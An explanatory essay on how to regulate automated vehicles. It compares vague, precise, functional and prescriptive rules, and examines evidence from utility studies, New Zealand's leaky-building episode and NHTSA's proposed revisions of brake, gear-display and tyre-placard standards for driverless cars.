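# Flexible and detailed regulation of automated vehicles

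## Kinds of vehicle rule and the terms used to describe them

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for at least part of a journey. Companies already put such vehicles on public roads, while engineers are still changing the sensors, the software and sometimes the basic layout. A government can state in general terms what the vehicle must achieve, or it can specify equipment, tests and numerical values. Supporters of general rules argue that they suit a changing technology. Critics answer that such rules tend to leave out the vehicle's communication with other vehicles, the road and remote staff. Both sides use words like "flexible", "performance-based" and "prescriptive", but often mean different things by them.

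### The automated driving system

The usual terms come from the engineering association SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or brief help from the car. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both, while the driver watches the road and supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task. A Level 3 system still needs a person ready to take over when it signals. At Level 4 the system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without help, and at Level 5 it can also drive wherever and whenever a human could.

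An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. The term covers only Levels 3 to 5. It excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment, so even a car with excellent emergency braking can be Level 0. The levels describe the roles that the design gives to the human and the system, regardless of what people do in practice, so a driver who stops watching the road in a Level 1 car is still its driver.

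The "stated conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an ADS is meant to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a lorry that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and on named roads. The ODD matters to rule-makers because a rule about pedestrians at night does not affect a vehicle that never drives after dusk. These definitions may change slightly, as the document's international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision.

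### Ends and means, vague and precise

Most arguments about flexible rules conflate two distinctions. One concerns what the rule governs. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter from an American study of high-hazard industries, separates commands about means from commands about ends. A command about means requires a firm to take some action, such as installing a particular type of valve. A command about ends requires it to reach or avoid some outcome, such as keeping sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit. From here on, a functional rule is one that states what a vehicle must achieve and leaves the means to the maker, while a prescriptive standard fixes the equipment, design or method.

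The other distinction is between loose (vague) and tight (precise) wording. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) gives the example of plants beside a railway line. A loose rule requires the railway to keep them from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight rule requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both rules specify ends, so under either one the railway may choose whether to cut, spray or pave.

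Rules about means vary in the same way. Australia's national guidelines for trials of automated vehicles ask organisers to see that vulnerable road users are "considered carefully", as Lee and Hess, in *Regulations for on-road testing of connected and automated vehicles*, point out. Considering is an action, and the guidelines leave its content open. The four combinations look like this:

| | Vague | Precise |
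|---|---|---|
| Ends | Keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard | Keep trackside plants at least three feet from the track |
| Means | Consider vulnerable road users carefully | Build the pipeline from a specified grade of steel |

Precision is more than one quality. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver illustrates this with three versions of a rule on when airline pilots must retire. "No pilot over sixty" is clear to everyone, but it grounds some fit pilots and may leave some unfit ones flying. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" of an accident comes close to the rule's aim, but people will read it differently. A set of tables combining age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors might sort pilots accurately, but would be laborious to use. Diver adds that a rule's clarity also depends on how people understand its words. If everyone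 in aviation had come to understand "unreasonable risk" as "older than sixty", the first two rules would be equally clear. A vague vehicle rule can likewise become fairly precise once an authority has decided enough cases under it.

A rule can require a precise result without specifying how to achieve it. A US example for ordinary cars is eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations). The car must warn its driver and then brake so that it does not touch a pedestrian mannequin. The tests in the dark take place at 0.2 lux or less, with separate tests for low beams and high beams. The system must work at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. The standard does not mention cameras, radar or any other type of sensor.

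The standard prescribes means as well as ends. It requires the maker to fit an automatic emergency braking system, and it specifies the driver's warning, including a tone of at least 800 hertz and a steady red symbol. Many rules combine the two, so it is safer to classify each requirement than the whole document.

A regulator that lets makers choose how to meet a standard must still judge what they can build. The automatic emergency braking standard applies to most new cars from September 2029. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, proposed delaying it to September 2031. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that NHTSA's administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the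 delay unnecessary and dangerous.

Requiring a result sometimes differs little from requiring a particular means of achieving it. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, discusses a remark from a 1988 American court case, *Wood v. General Motors*, that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark differs little from requiring cars to have lights. That is true as long as lights are the only practical way to see. The Center replies that infrared equipment might one day be cheaper, and the two rules would then have different effects. The freedom a functional rule gives therefore depends partly on how many solutions engineers have found.

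The discretion a rule leaves also depends on its breadth. A rule may address the final harm or only one small contribution to it. The National Academies describe American vehicle standards as mostly narrow, with separate rules for lighting, braking, stability and occupant protection. Fuel economy rules are broader because they set an average for a maker's whole fleet without regulating weight, engines or aerodynamics. Coglianese and Nash note that a performance standard for a single pump may leave a firm hardly any discretion. A broad safety target may also leave hardly any if the regulator dictates the computer model the firm must use to show that it meets the target.

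### One hazard under four rules

Suppose a government wants automated vehicles to avoid people crossing unlit roads. The four wordings below are invented for illustration.

- A vague aim: "The vehicle shall take all reasonable steps to avoid pedestrians at night."
- A performance test: "At 60 km/h on an unlit track, the vehicle shall stop short of a crossing dummy in at least 19 of 20 runs."
- A required sensor: "The vehicle shall carry a forward-facing thermal camera that can detect a person at 60 metres."
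- A duty to document: "The maker shall record how it identified the hazard of pedestrians at night, what it did about it, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable."

Under the vague aim, the maker has to work out what "reasonable steps" are without knowing whether the authority or a court will agree, and it may find out only after a crash. Workplace safety law in the United States contains a duty of this kind, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. Vagueness gives the firm more room to choose and the regulator more room to object, as Coglianese and Nash observe of the railway.

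A performance test sets a measurable pass or fail criterion for a result and a fixed procedure for testing it. It is still a functional rule, but whoever writes it does most of the interpreting. The writer must choose the dummy, its clothing and path, the speed, the light, the number of runs and the pass rate. If the runs are independent, a vehicle that hits the dummy one time in ten on average would still pass the invented test about 39 per cent of the time. Requiring 20 successes out of 20 would cut that to 12 per cent, but would also fail more good vehicles by chance.

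A poorly chosen test can do harm. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) reports that the first American air bag test used dummies the size of an average adult man. Air bags that passed it put children and smaller adults at additional risk, and the government wrote a better test only after this became apparent. Standard No. 127 also has limits, since its tests take place on dry pavement, without rain or fog. Passing them is not direct evidence of how a vehicle will perform on a wet night.

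The United States has not yet chosen tests for an ADS. NHTSA plans to seek public comment on how to assess such systems, according to the regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget. The agency expects to develop "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests of driving skills. An ADS performs the whole driving task, whereas an emergency brake performs only one function, so someone must decide which parts of the driving task to test.

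The sensor requirement is a prescriptive standard, so the rule-writer does nearly all the interpreting and leaves little to the maker. An inspector can check that the camera is there and measure its range. The rule-writer has already calculated, for everyone, whether 60 metres is enough. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h, and about 69 metres from 100 km/h. The invented camera's range would be long enough at 60 km/h but too short at 100 km/h, and a maker could comply with the rule in both cases.

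The duty to document is a process requirement: a duty to run and document a safety process, rather than to reach a stated result or use a stated part. Here the maker interprets the hazard and defends its answer in writing. The authority then has to judge whether the reasoning is any good, which takes more expertise than looking for a camera. Three further terms belong with this kind of rule:

- A safety management system is the organisation and procedures by which a maker controls safety from design to use on the road.
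- A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is free of unreasonable risk. UN Regulation No. 185, the driverless vehicle regulation of 2026, makes it a legal requirement.
- In-service monitoring is the duty to watch vehicles after release and report safety-relevant events to the authority.

Process requirements cause much of the confusion over labels. Some regulators call them "performance-based" because they leave the design of the product to the firm. The National Academies classify them as rules about means because they require managers to perform particular tasks, such as analysing risks and revising plans. Both descriptions are partly right, since the maker can choose the sensor but must still do the analysis.

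### Binding law, guidance and approval

Any of the four wordings could appear in a binding law or in guidance, which is official advice that carries no penalty if ignored. Whether a text is binding does not depend on how precise it is. The SAE levels are precise definitions, but SAE International leaves their use voluntary. AAMVA, the association of North American officials who administer motor vehicle laws, offers more than a hundred pages of voluntary recommendations in its *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2024). They are meant for states and provinces that choose to regulate, and a state that copies a recommendation into its own law makes it binding there. The American duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards is vaguely worded, but it is law, and employers who breach it face penalties.

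Lee and Hess distinguish two systems for establishing that a vehicle meets a binding rule. Under type approval, which the European Union and Australia use, an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the maker declares that a vehicle meets the standards and the authority checks afterwards.

A vague rule works differently under type approval and self-certification. In a type-approval country, an official must decide before the first sale whether a maker has taken "all reasonable steps", and can refuse approval. Under self-certification, the maker alone decides at first, and any disagreement arises after the vehicles are on the road. A performance test fits either system more easily, because the maker and the authority can run the same procedure and compare results.

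### Messages from outside the vehicle

All four invented rules concern what one vehicle carries or does, or what its maker writes down. An automated vehicle may also depend on information it receives from elsewhere. V2X, short for "vehicle to everything", is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, infrastructure or road users. A car could signal that it is braking hard, a traffic light could transmit the time left until it turns red, and a pedestrian's device could signal that someone is about to cross. AAMVA calls a vehicle with V2X equipment a "connected vehicle". Connection and automation are separate properties, since a car with a human driver can have V2X and an ADS can drive without it.

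Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere sends to the ADS while it continues driving. In one example from SAE International, a driverless vehicle stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the ADS to proceed. In another example, the assistant draws a new path around unexpected roadworks, and the ADS follows it. The ADS does all the steering and braking in both cases. If the remote person steers or brakes in real time, the activity is remote driving, which SAE International does not count as driving automation.

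A pedestrian whose device announces their presence by radio is not a remote driver or a remote assistant, because the message, like a hand signal, describes a condition on the road and the ADS decides what to do about it. A remote assistant responds to a particular vehicle that cannot manage a situation, and may give it a new goal. V2X communication, such as the pedestrian's message, works only if vehicles and devices from many makers use compatible radios and messages, whereas a company can set up remote assistance for its own fleet with its own staff and a mobile network.

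## The argument for loose rules while a technology is immature

The usual case for loose rules is about timing. Its supporters need not dislike detail, only detail that comes too early. The argument has four premises:

1. Regulators know little about the risks of a new technology.
2. Its designs change faster than an authority can amend its rules.
3. A detailed rule favours the design that its writers had in mind.
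4. Experience will show what is worth specifying.

The conclusion is that an authority should state the result it wants in general terms for now, and add detail later.

The International Transport Forum's *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2015) applied this reasoning to vehicles. The Forum is an intergovernmental body at the OECD, and the main authors were Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, and Joakim Svensson, a director at Volvo. They warned that premature rules can write unrealistic expectations, high or low, into law, and that regulation might lock in one route to automation when another would have been better. The Forum's corporate board paid for the work, and vehicle manufacturers have an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, the first warning is supported by how widely forecasts varied at the time, with some manufacturers promising highly automated vehicles by 2016 and others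 giving dates as late as 2030.

The Forum used Michigan as its example of acting too soon. The state had recently banned automated vehicles for every purpose except research and development testing. This ruled out any pilot service that was not strictly a test, while some states with no special law could accommodate one. The ban was specific about how the vehicles could be used rather than about their sensors or software, but that specificity caused problems too.

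A detailed rule tends to favour existing designs because its writers have to start from vehicles they can inspect. In 2015 the Forum saw some makers relying on links to other cars and to the road, and others relying mainly on the vehicle's own sensors. A rule that required road links would have burdened the makers who relied on sensors, and a rule that tested only sensors would have given no credit for a good link. Older American standards for brakes and controls were written for vehicles with a human driver and became an obstacle of this kind. Foucart and Li, in *Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation*, cite research in which standards restrict technological variety and consumers' choices. They also cite research in which firms benefit from standards by learning the industry best practice recorded in them.

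The last premise is the weakest of the four. An authority learns from experience only if someone collects the data, and a vague rule does not by itself require anyone to do so. The Forum suggested that developers share data about their products and processes in return for more flexible regulation.

### What follows and what does not

These premises are a good reason not to mandate a particular sensor or layout yet, but a weaker reason to keep the rules vague. A precise performance test, like the one for emergency braking, leaves the choice of sensor open and can remain usable even if designs change considerably. Only ignorance about the risks themselves (which situations matter, and how much safety to demand) is a reason to avoid precise performance requirements as well as precise design requirements.

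A loose rule can still be mandatory, since a general duty can be binding. If regulators know so little about automated vehicles, a small trial or a temporary ban is as reasonable as allowing the vehicles on the road under a permissive rule. The Forum itself suggested allowing limited uses, such as slow driving in towns, before any blanket set of rules.

The argument does not apply to some parts of a vehicle. Tyre designs change slowly, and radio messages need a common format from the start, however new the technology.

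Once designs settle and evidence accumulates, the same reasoning supports detailed rules, so an authority that adopts a loose rule should decide at the outset what evidence it will review and when. Delaying detailed rules also has a lasting effect, because vehicles sold under the loose rule stay on the road for years after they are outdated. To address this, the Forum suggested monitoring, over-the-air software updates, and designs that leave room for new sensors.

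### When detail is worth its cost

Legal scholars studied this problem long before automated vehicles. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated it as a question of when a law's content is decided. Kaplow calls a law a "rule" if the authority decides its content before people act, and a "standard" if a court or official decides it afterwards. Engineers use "standard" in nearly the opposite sense, so this section refers to detailed and vague rules instead.

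Whether a rule is detailed or vague, somebody has to find out how much care is enough. With a detailed rule, the authority does this once, in advance. With a vague rule, each firm has to estimate the answer before it acts, and an official or judge has to work it out again when a case comes up. A detailed rule therefore takes more work to write but less to apply, so the extra work is worthwhile when people apply the rule often. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires, whereas those under a vague rule may guess wrong.

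Kaplow also distinguishes when a rule's content is decided from how complex the rule is. A simple rule such as "No pilot over sixty" settles in advance who may fly, as do Diver's complex medical tables, so an authority can provide early certainty without writing a long rule.

When a technology is immature, new designs can make a detailed rule obsolete before its savings cover the extra cost of writing it. In a hypothetical case, if a detailed rule costs 10 units more to write than a vague one and saves 0.1 units each time somebody applies it, it breaks even after 100 decisions. If new designs make it obsolete after 50 decisions, the authority loses 5 units overall. If it lasts for 200, the authority gains 10.

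The authority does not know in advance how long a detailed rule will last. Let *p* be the chance that the rule is obsolete after 50 decisions, and assume that otherwise it lasts for 200. Writing it now then gains 10 − 15*p* on average, which is positive as long as *p* is below two thirds. The authority could instead keep the vague rule for the first 50 decisions and write the detailed one only if designs have settled by then. That gains 5 units if they have (150 decisions at 0.1, less the 10 for writing) and nothing if they have not, or 5 − 5*p* on average. Waiting is better once *p* exceeds one half. At *p* = 0.6, writing now gains 1 unit and waiting gains 2. So waiting can be better even when writing the detailed rule now would produce a net gain on average.

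The calculation leaves out the largest items, which are the harm done if a vague rule lets a dangerous vehicle through or an obsolete detailed rule keeps a safer one out. It also assumes that after 50 decisions the authority can tell whether designs have settled. If nobody has been collecting the evidence, the authority will have given up the savings and still won't know whether designs have settled.

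Kaplow's reasoning gives grounds for both vague and detailed rules on automated vehicles. Millions of drivers apply a speed limit every day, while only a few companies apply a rule on how to design an automated driving system, and that small number favours a vague rule. But a company may spend years building a vehicle around a guess about what the authority will accept, so the saving from each clear answer could be large.

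### What studies of firms have found

Majumdar and Marcus (2001), in *Rules Versus Discretion*, tested whether flexible regulation reduces firms' productivity less than rigid regulation does. They gave each of the 150 largest investor-owned electric utilities in the United States in 1990 an efficiency score between 0 and 1, comparing the electricity it sold with the plant, staff and purchased power it used. The average was 0.78. They then calculated the share of each utility's plant, by value, that was equipment for controlling air, water or solid-waste pollution.

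Air and water law left utilities little choice because the Environmental Protection Agency based its requirements on the best available technology and enforced strict deadlines. Waste law set ambitious goals and favored reducing waste at its source, but it set no comparable deadlines and left the methods largely to states and firms. A utility could burn a different grade of coal, sell its ash to make concrete, or pay someone to take the waste away.

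Utilities with more waste equipment were more efficient, and those with more air or water equipment were less efficient. With size, research spending, region and other factors held constant, each additional standard deviation of waste equipment was associated with an increase of 0.19 standard deviations in the logarithm of the efficiency score. The same increase in air or water equipment was associated with a decrease of 0.13 or 0.12 standard deviations, respectively. When Majumdar and Marcus repeated the analysis with another statistical method, the results for air and waste held up, but the water result was no longer significant.

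The study compares only three main kinds of equipment, so any other difference between ash and smoke, such as the fact that ash can be sold, could produce the same pattern. The data cover a single year. The study measures productivity, so a rigid air rule could look bad in the results even if it cleaned the air. Majumdar and Marcus also concede that some local waste rules were rigid.

They recommend strict goals, enough time and free choice of means, and they consider too much discretion as much of a problem as too much law. That supports functional rules but not vague ones. As an essay in The Regulatory Review argues, "flexible" means little until one compares the rules' stringency, specificity, structure and scope.

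Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017), in *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, come closer to the question of immaturity. They used the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, a survey of firms, to see how regulation and formal standards affect innovation efficiency, roughly what firms get out of their innovation effort. Formal standards are technical documents from recognised standards bodies, and firms can usually choose whether to follow them. The effects reversed with the uncertainty of the market:

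| | Low market uncertainty | High market uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standards | Lower innovation efficiency | Higher innovation efficiency |
| Regulation | Higher innovation efficiency | Lower innovation efficiency |

The right-hand column supports the case against early binding rules, but it weakens the objection to early detail, because formal standards are usually detailed. On this evidence, detailed but voluntary documents, such as SAE International's definitions, might be the better choice in an uncertain market. However, the comparison is between two kinds of document, so it does not isolate the effect of how precise the wording is.

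Reviews of the wider literature are inconclusive. The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Regulation and Innovation* (2025) finds that standards help mature industries but may restrict radical innovation in volatile markets, which seems to conflict with the German result. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, a review across industries, finds that effects vary greatly from case to case, but that flexible regulation generally helps innovation and uncertainty about future policy can stifle it. A vague vehicle rule creates both flexibility and uncertainty, since the maker may choose any design but does not know which ones the authority will later reject.

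This work gives some reason to expect that makers will do better if they can choose how to comply. But none of it measures road safety, and productivity figures cannot be used to estimate how many people a loose rule would leave exposed to a bad design.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand tried functional rules on its whole building industry. The Building Act 1991 and a code in force from January 1993 replaced prescriptive requirements with statements of what a building must achieve. According to Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, the aim was innovation and efficiency. A builder could propose an "alternative solution" and show that it met the code through tests, expert advice or comparison with approved documents. The Act also let private certifiers compete with local councils for inspection work.

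From the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style of house became popular in New Zealand. It had no eaves, and a continuous skin of plaster or fibre cement covered the timber frame, often with no gap behind it for water to drain away. From 1995 the timber was often untreated. Heavy rain in New Zealand tends to come with wind, which drove water into cracks and joints, and the frames rotted. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 dwellings were affected, with a central forecast of 42,000 at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

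In *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of the episode, Mumford judges that the regime demonstrably failed. In 2004 the government replaced it with a more conservative regime that was still performance-based.

Sources disagree about how far the code was to blame. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, note that many people treat the affair as the classic example of how not to do performance-based regulation, but question whether the law was the cause. Mosley, a former local government manager, points to political pressure to reduce building costs. *Weathertight homes*, from the business ministry (MBIE), calls the affair a wide-scale regulatory failure but also says the houses did not comply with the code. An opinion article in the trade magazine Building Today says not one leaky building complied.

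That is a poor defence of the code. If the law requires walls to keep water out, every leaking wall is a breach, but nobody can see the breach until the wall leaks. The article more usefully points out that the official ready-made solution for outer walls covered three types of cladding only nominally and gave windows no meaningful coverage, on the assumption that architects would work out the rest.

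Layton cites the political scientist Peter May, who thought that the leaks would also have appeared under the old prescriptive rules, as similar ones did in British Columbia and the United States, but that the old system would very likely have caught them before they became a crisis. If so, the main problem was how slowly news of failures spread. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* blames local enforcement with weak feedback. *The BIA and leaky buildings* recounts that one council later went to court, saying that the national building authority had found its inspections satisfactory in 1995 and then condemned the same practices in 2003. The Supreme Court held that the authority had little or no liability.

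Layton also argues that NZ$11.3 billion overstates what the reform cost. Converting to 1991 prices halves the figure, and discounting future repairs at 8 per cent a year reduces it to NZ$1.9 billion. Layton then subtracts tax and the cost of leaks that would have happened anyway, adds an amount for other buildings, and arrives at NZ$1.43 billion. Builders put up about NZ$77 billion worth of buildings between 1993 and 2005, so a productivity gain of about 1.8 per cent would have covered the loss, leaving aside damage to health. This estimate favours the reform because Layton discounts the repairs but apparently not the building work. Treating both the same way raises the break-even gain above 3 per cent. Layton also does not measure whether any gain occurred.

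Faults can be easier to find and fix in automated vehicles than in houses. A single national authority can see reports from every fleet, and a maker can often correct software remotely, whereas a rotten frame needs a builder. But a fault that appears only in rare conditions may stay hidden for years, as the rot did.

### Objections and replies

A vague duty can deter investment, because a maker that cannot tell what will satisfy the authority may decide not to build. The International Transport Forum accepts that specific rules can give companies the legal clarity they need. Defenders of loose rules reply that this clarity lasts only as long as the rule does. They can also cite the Forum's observation that makers' worries about liability probably come at least as much from not knowing how the vehicles will perform, which no wording of the rules can fix. An authority can also publish solutions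 that it will accept without making them compulsory. New Zealand did this in its building rules, but its list was far too short for the houses people were building.

Loose rules can also hide weak enforcement. It is hard to show that an authority is neglecting a duty when it has never said what counts as a breach. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, found that accountability fell short under newer regimes for building and fire safety, food safety and nuclear plants, where regulators had moved from prescribing actions to regulating systems or results.

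Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that the support for performance-based rules remains largely theoretical, and that they work badly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Volkswagen evaded precise American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, so precision alone does not protect against a firm that cheats.

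An authority that regulates one result can overlook others, even when no one cheats. Coglianese also gives the example of American regulators who required medicine containers that children could not open. Adults found them hard to open too, and many left the bottles open, which put children at more risk.

The reply is that firms can cheat under any kind of rule. Coglianese agrees, but holds that performance standards may make some of these problems more likely. The practical answer is to attach reporting and monitoring duties to the loose rule from the beginning. These duties can be quite detailed without fixing the vehicle's design.

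Vague and detailed rules both need expert regulators, though this need is sometimes raised as another objection to vague ones. Detailed rules need the expertise earlier, when hardly anyone has it. But one good team can write a detailed rule for a whole country, while every office that applies a vague rule needs people who can judge an unfamiliar design. New Zealand relied on local councils and private certifiers to make these judgments. A country with one vehicle authority has an easier task if that authority can hire engineers who understand the systems.

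Finally, loose rules may favour firms that know the regulator. If firms learn the real requirements by talking to officials, a company with an office near the ministry will learn them before a newcomer does. The Forum's advice that informal dialogue is often preferable to specific rules carries this risk, and May warns of subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the firms it oversees. Defenders of loose rules answer that detailed rules also favour insiders, because some firms' engineers help to write them and the text then suits those firms' designs. An authority can reduce the advantage of established firms by publishing each decision with its reasons, so that newcomers can read what those firms learned in meetings. Makers may resist this where the reasons reveal how their systems work.

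## United States vehicle standards written around a human driver

American law leaves little room for vague vehicle standards. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 created NHTSA and directed it to set minimum standards for vehicle performance, called the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Standards numbered in the 100s mostly concern avoiding crashes, and those in the 200s mostly concern protecting people during a crash. Under the Act, a standard must be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and use objective terms. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) adds that test procedures must also be objective and must enable a manufacturer to ensure that its vehicle complies.

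Objective terms are especially important under self-certification, because a manufacturer could not know whether its own declaration was true if compliance depended on an inspector's opinion. NHTSA therefore specifies the speed, the conditions and the result needed to pass, as it did for emergency braking. A duty to take "all reasonable steps" would be too subjective. A duty to present a convincing safety case probably would be too, because two competent officials can disagree about whether an argument is convincing.

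The Act calls for performance requirements rather than design requirements, so that manufacturers can choose how to comply. Many standards nevertheless prescribe hardware, perhaps because it is easy to check objectively whether a car has a part such as a pedal. NHTSA concedes in *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) that it cannot always foresee new technology and has sometimes drafted standards that obstruct it.

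### The brake standard, No. 135

NHTSA published its standard for light vehicle brakes, No. 135, in 1995, assuming that every vehicle would have a human driver. Under the standard, the service brakes, which slow a moving car, "shall be activated by means of a foot control" (quoted in the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR*, 2026). The parking brake must have a hand or foot control.

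The standard also limits a car's stopping distance. That limit makes as much sense without a driver as with one, because a pedestrian in the road is in the same danger whether a person or a computer applies the brakes. The foot control is a means of braking that is useful only if there is a driver to press it. In a car that nobody is supposed to drive, a pedal may even be dangerous. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, a passenger could press it by accident and override the ADS.

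The two requirements are partly linked because the test procedures specify the force on the brake pedal. A car without a pedal cannot take the tests as written, even if its brakes are good.

On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to revise the standard. The changes depend on a term the agency defined in 2022, "manually operated driving controls", which are controls that let an occupant steer or change speed continuously in real time. A car that has such controls must still meet the old requirements for them, even if an ADS does all the driving. The table lists the main clauses as Sidley describes them.

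| No. 135 now | Proposal for vehicles without manual controls |
|---|---|
| The car must stop within set distances | No change |
| A foot pedal works the service brakes | On-board systems work them |
| A hand or foot control works the parking brake | On-board systems work it |
| Tests specify the force on the pedal | Tests use the maker's specification for the input to the brake control |
| The driver must be able to see the brake warning light | People in every seat must be able to see it |
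| The warning light comes on when the parking brake is applied | No longer required |
| The parking brake must be of a friction type | No longer required, for any vehicle |
| The parking brake must stay engaged by mechanical means alone and hold the car for five minutes on a 20 per cent slope | No change |

The limits on pedal force presumably exist so that ordinary people can stop the car. An electric actuator doesn't depend on a driver's strength, so under the proposal the actuator counts as the brake control, and the manufacturer may specify the signal sent to it. This gives the manufacturer some control over the test, but it cannot change the required stopping distance.

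NHTSA addresses the risk of a lost connection by requiring on-board systems to work the brakes, which rules out a car that relies on an outside command to brake. The standards otherwise have little to do with communication, since the agency abandoned the radio standard it had proposed as No. 150. Chemical Facility Security News had expressed hope for cybersecurity requirements because an ADS relies so much on electronics, but Sidley's account of the proposal mentions none.

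NHTSA wants passengers to see the warning light because they have to decide whether to use the vehicle. They do not need to know that the parking brake is on, because the ADS monitors that itself.

The friction requirement has little to do with automation. NHTSA carried it over from an older standard, written when the parking brake also had to serve as an emergency brake. A mechanical lock on the drivetrain can hold a parked car just as well. The agency would keep the other prescriptive clause, on mechanical engagement, because a parking brake that needed electricity to stay on could release if the power failed. The proposal would also delete tests that predate anti-lock brakes and correct old typographical errors in the brake temperatures and pedal forces.

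Removing the brake pedal also removes a way for people on board to stop the car. NHTSA takes no position for now on how a passenger should be able to tell a driverless car to stop, or how the car should respond. The proposal also does not cover whether the ADS brakes at the right moment, so a car could pass every test in No. 135 and still fail to brake for a child.

For now, the agency relies on its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls while it prepares separate tests of driving competence. From mid-June to the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS. By July 2026, its follow-up on these reports and on those about Level 2 systems had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

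NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period on No. 135 to 26 August at a law firm's request. The agency does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so a brake pedal is still required.

### Gear displays and tyre placards

Other standards need smaller changes. No. 102 requires a display of the gear positions and the selected gear in view of the driver, to stop drivers from choosing the wrong gear and accelerating unexpectedly. NHTSA reasons in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) that an ADS already has information about which gear it has selected, and that passengers could not tell from the display what the car is about to do. The proposal would add nine words to the standard, exempting vehicles without manually operated driving controls. Makers could still fit a display.

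For those nine words, NHTSA had to publish a notice, allow a month for comments, and provide statements on small businesses, the environment and the powers of the states. A new standard normally takes effect at least 180 days after the agency issues it, but NHTSA suggested waiving the delay here. It did not estimate the savings. It expects that, without the change, manufacturers would apply for exemptions rather than install an unneeded display.

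No. 110 requires a placard with tyre and loading information on the driver's side of the car. A vehicle without manual controls may not have a driver's side, so on 1 April 2026 NHTSA proposed letting such a vehicle carry the placard on its left. Comments closed on 1 May, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA's Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026). A similar proposal, published on the same day as the one on No. 102, would exempt these vehicles from Nos. 103 and 104, which cover defrosting and wiping the windscreen. At the end of July, NHTSA still described all these changes as proposals.

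### The review of 81 standards

In 2017 NHTSA began a systematic search for such problems and published the last of four volumes of findings in December 2025. The researchers examined both the requirements and the test procedures, with help from dozens of industry and safety experts. Where a standard hindered a new design, they drew up options for a "technical translation", a change that keeps the same level of safety without assuming a human driver.

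The agency gives the total as 81 standards, which matches the sum of the lists for the four volumes. But some standards appear more than once, and No. 219 appears in three volumes. Counting each standard once leaves 63, plus a set of general provisions.

Some of the obstacles are references to a driver, as in Standard No. 110. Others are test procedures that require a person to do something, such as press a pedal. Unconventional seating may also make it difficult to meet the standards for protecting occupants in a crash.

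A reference to the driver's side is easy to reword, but a test that relies on a driver's controls can be hard to replace. If a car has no brake pedal, a tester could have the maker program the stop into the car, attach a separate controller, simulate the stop, or test a version of the car with a pedal added. Programming the stop still tests a real car, but the tester has to depend on the maker's software. A simulation is only as accurate as its model, and a car with an added pedal differs slightly from the car on sale. In a 2019 notice, NHTSA asked for comments on how suitable various approaches to this problem were.

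NHTSA plans to rewrite some standards to require a function where they now rely on a driver. No. 111, on mirrors and rear cameras, uses cylinders in its tests as the objects to be detected. According to Sidley, NHTSA plans to set "functional requirements" for vehicles without human drivers to detect those cylinders. The agency also plans to revise No. 126, on stability control, which assumes that someone is turning a steering wheel.

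### Requirements that have outlived their purpose

In January 2026 NHTSA asked the public to identify more outdated requirements, which it called "vestigial" (Federal Register, 2026). It asked in particular about requirements for superseded hardware and tests that cannot be run on a car without manual controls. The agency argues that many standards specify hardware and test inputs suited to the 1970s or 1980s, and that manufacturers end up designing for the test instead of for safety.

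This admission is notable because the agency's statute calls for performance standards. But the notice names no outdated standards and gives no figures, and the agency asks commenters to supply the evidence. The agency issued the notice in response to presidential orders to reduce regulation, so it was not looking for standards that are too weak.

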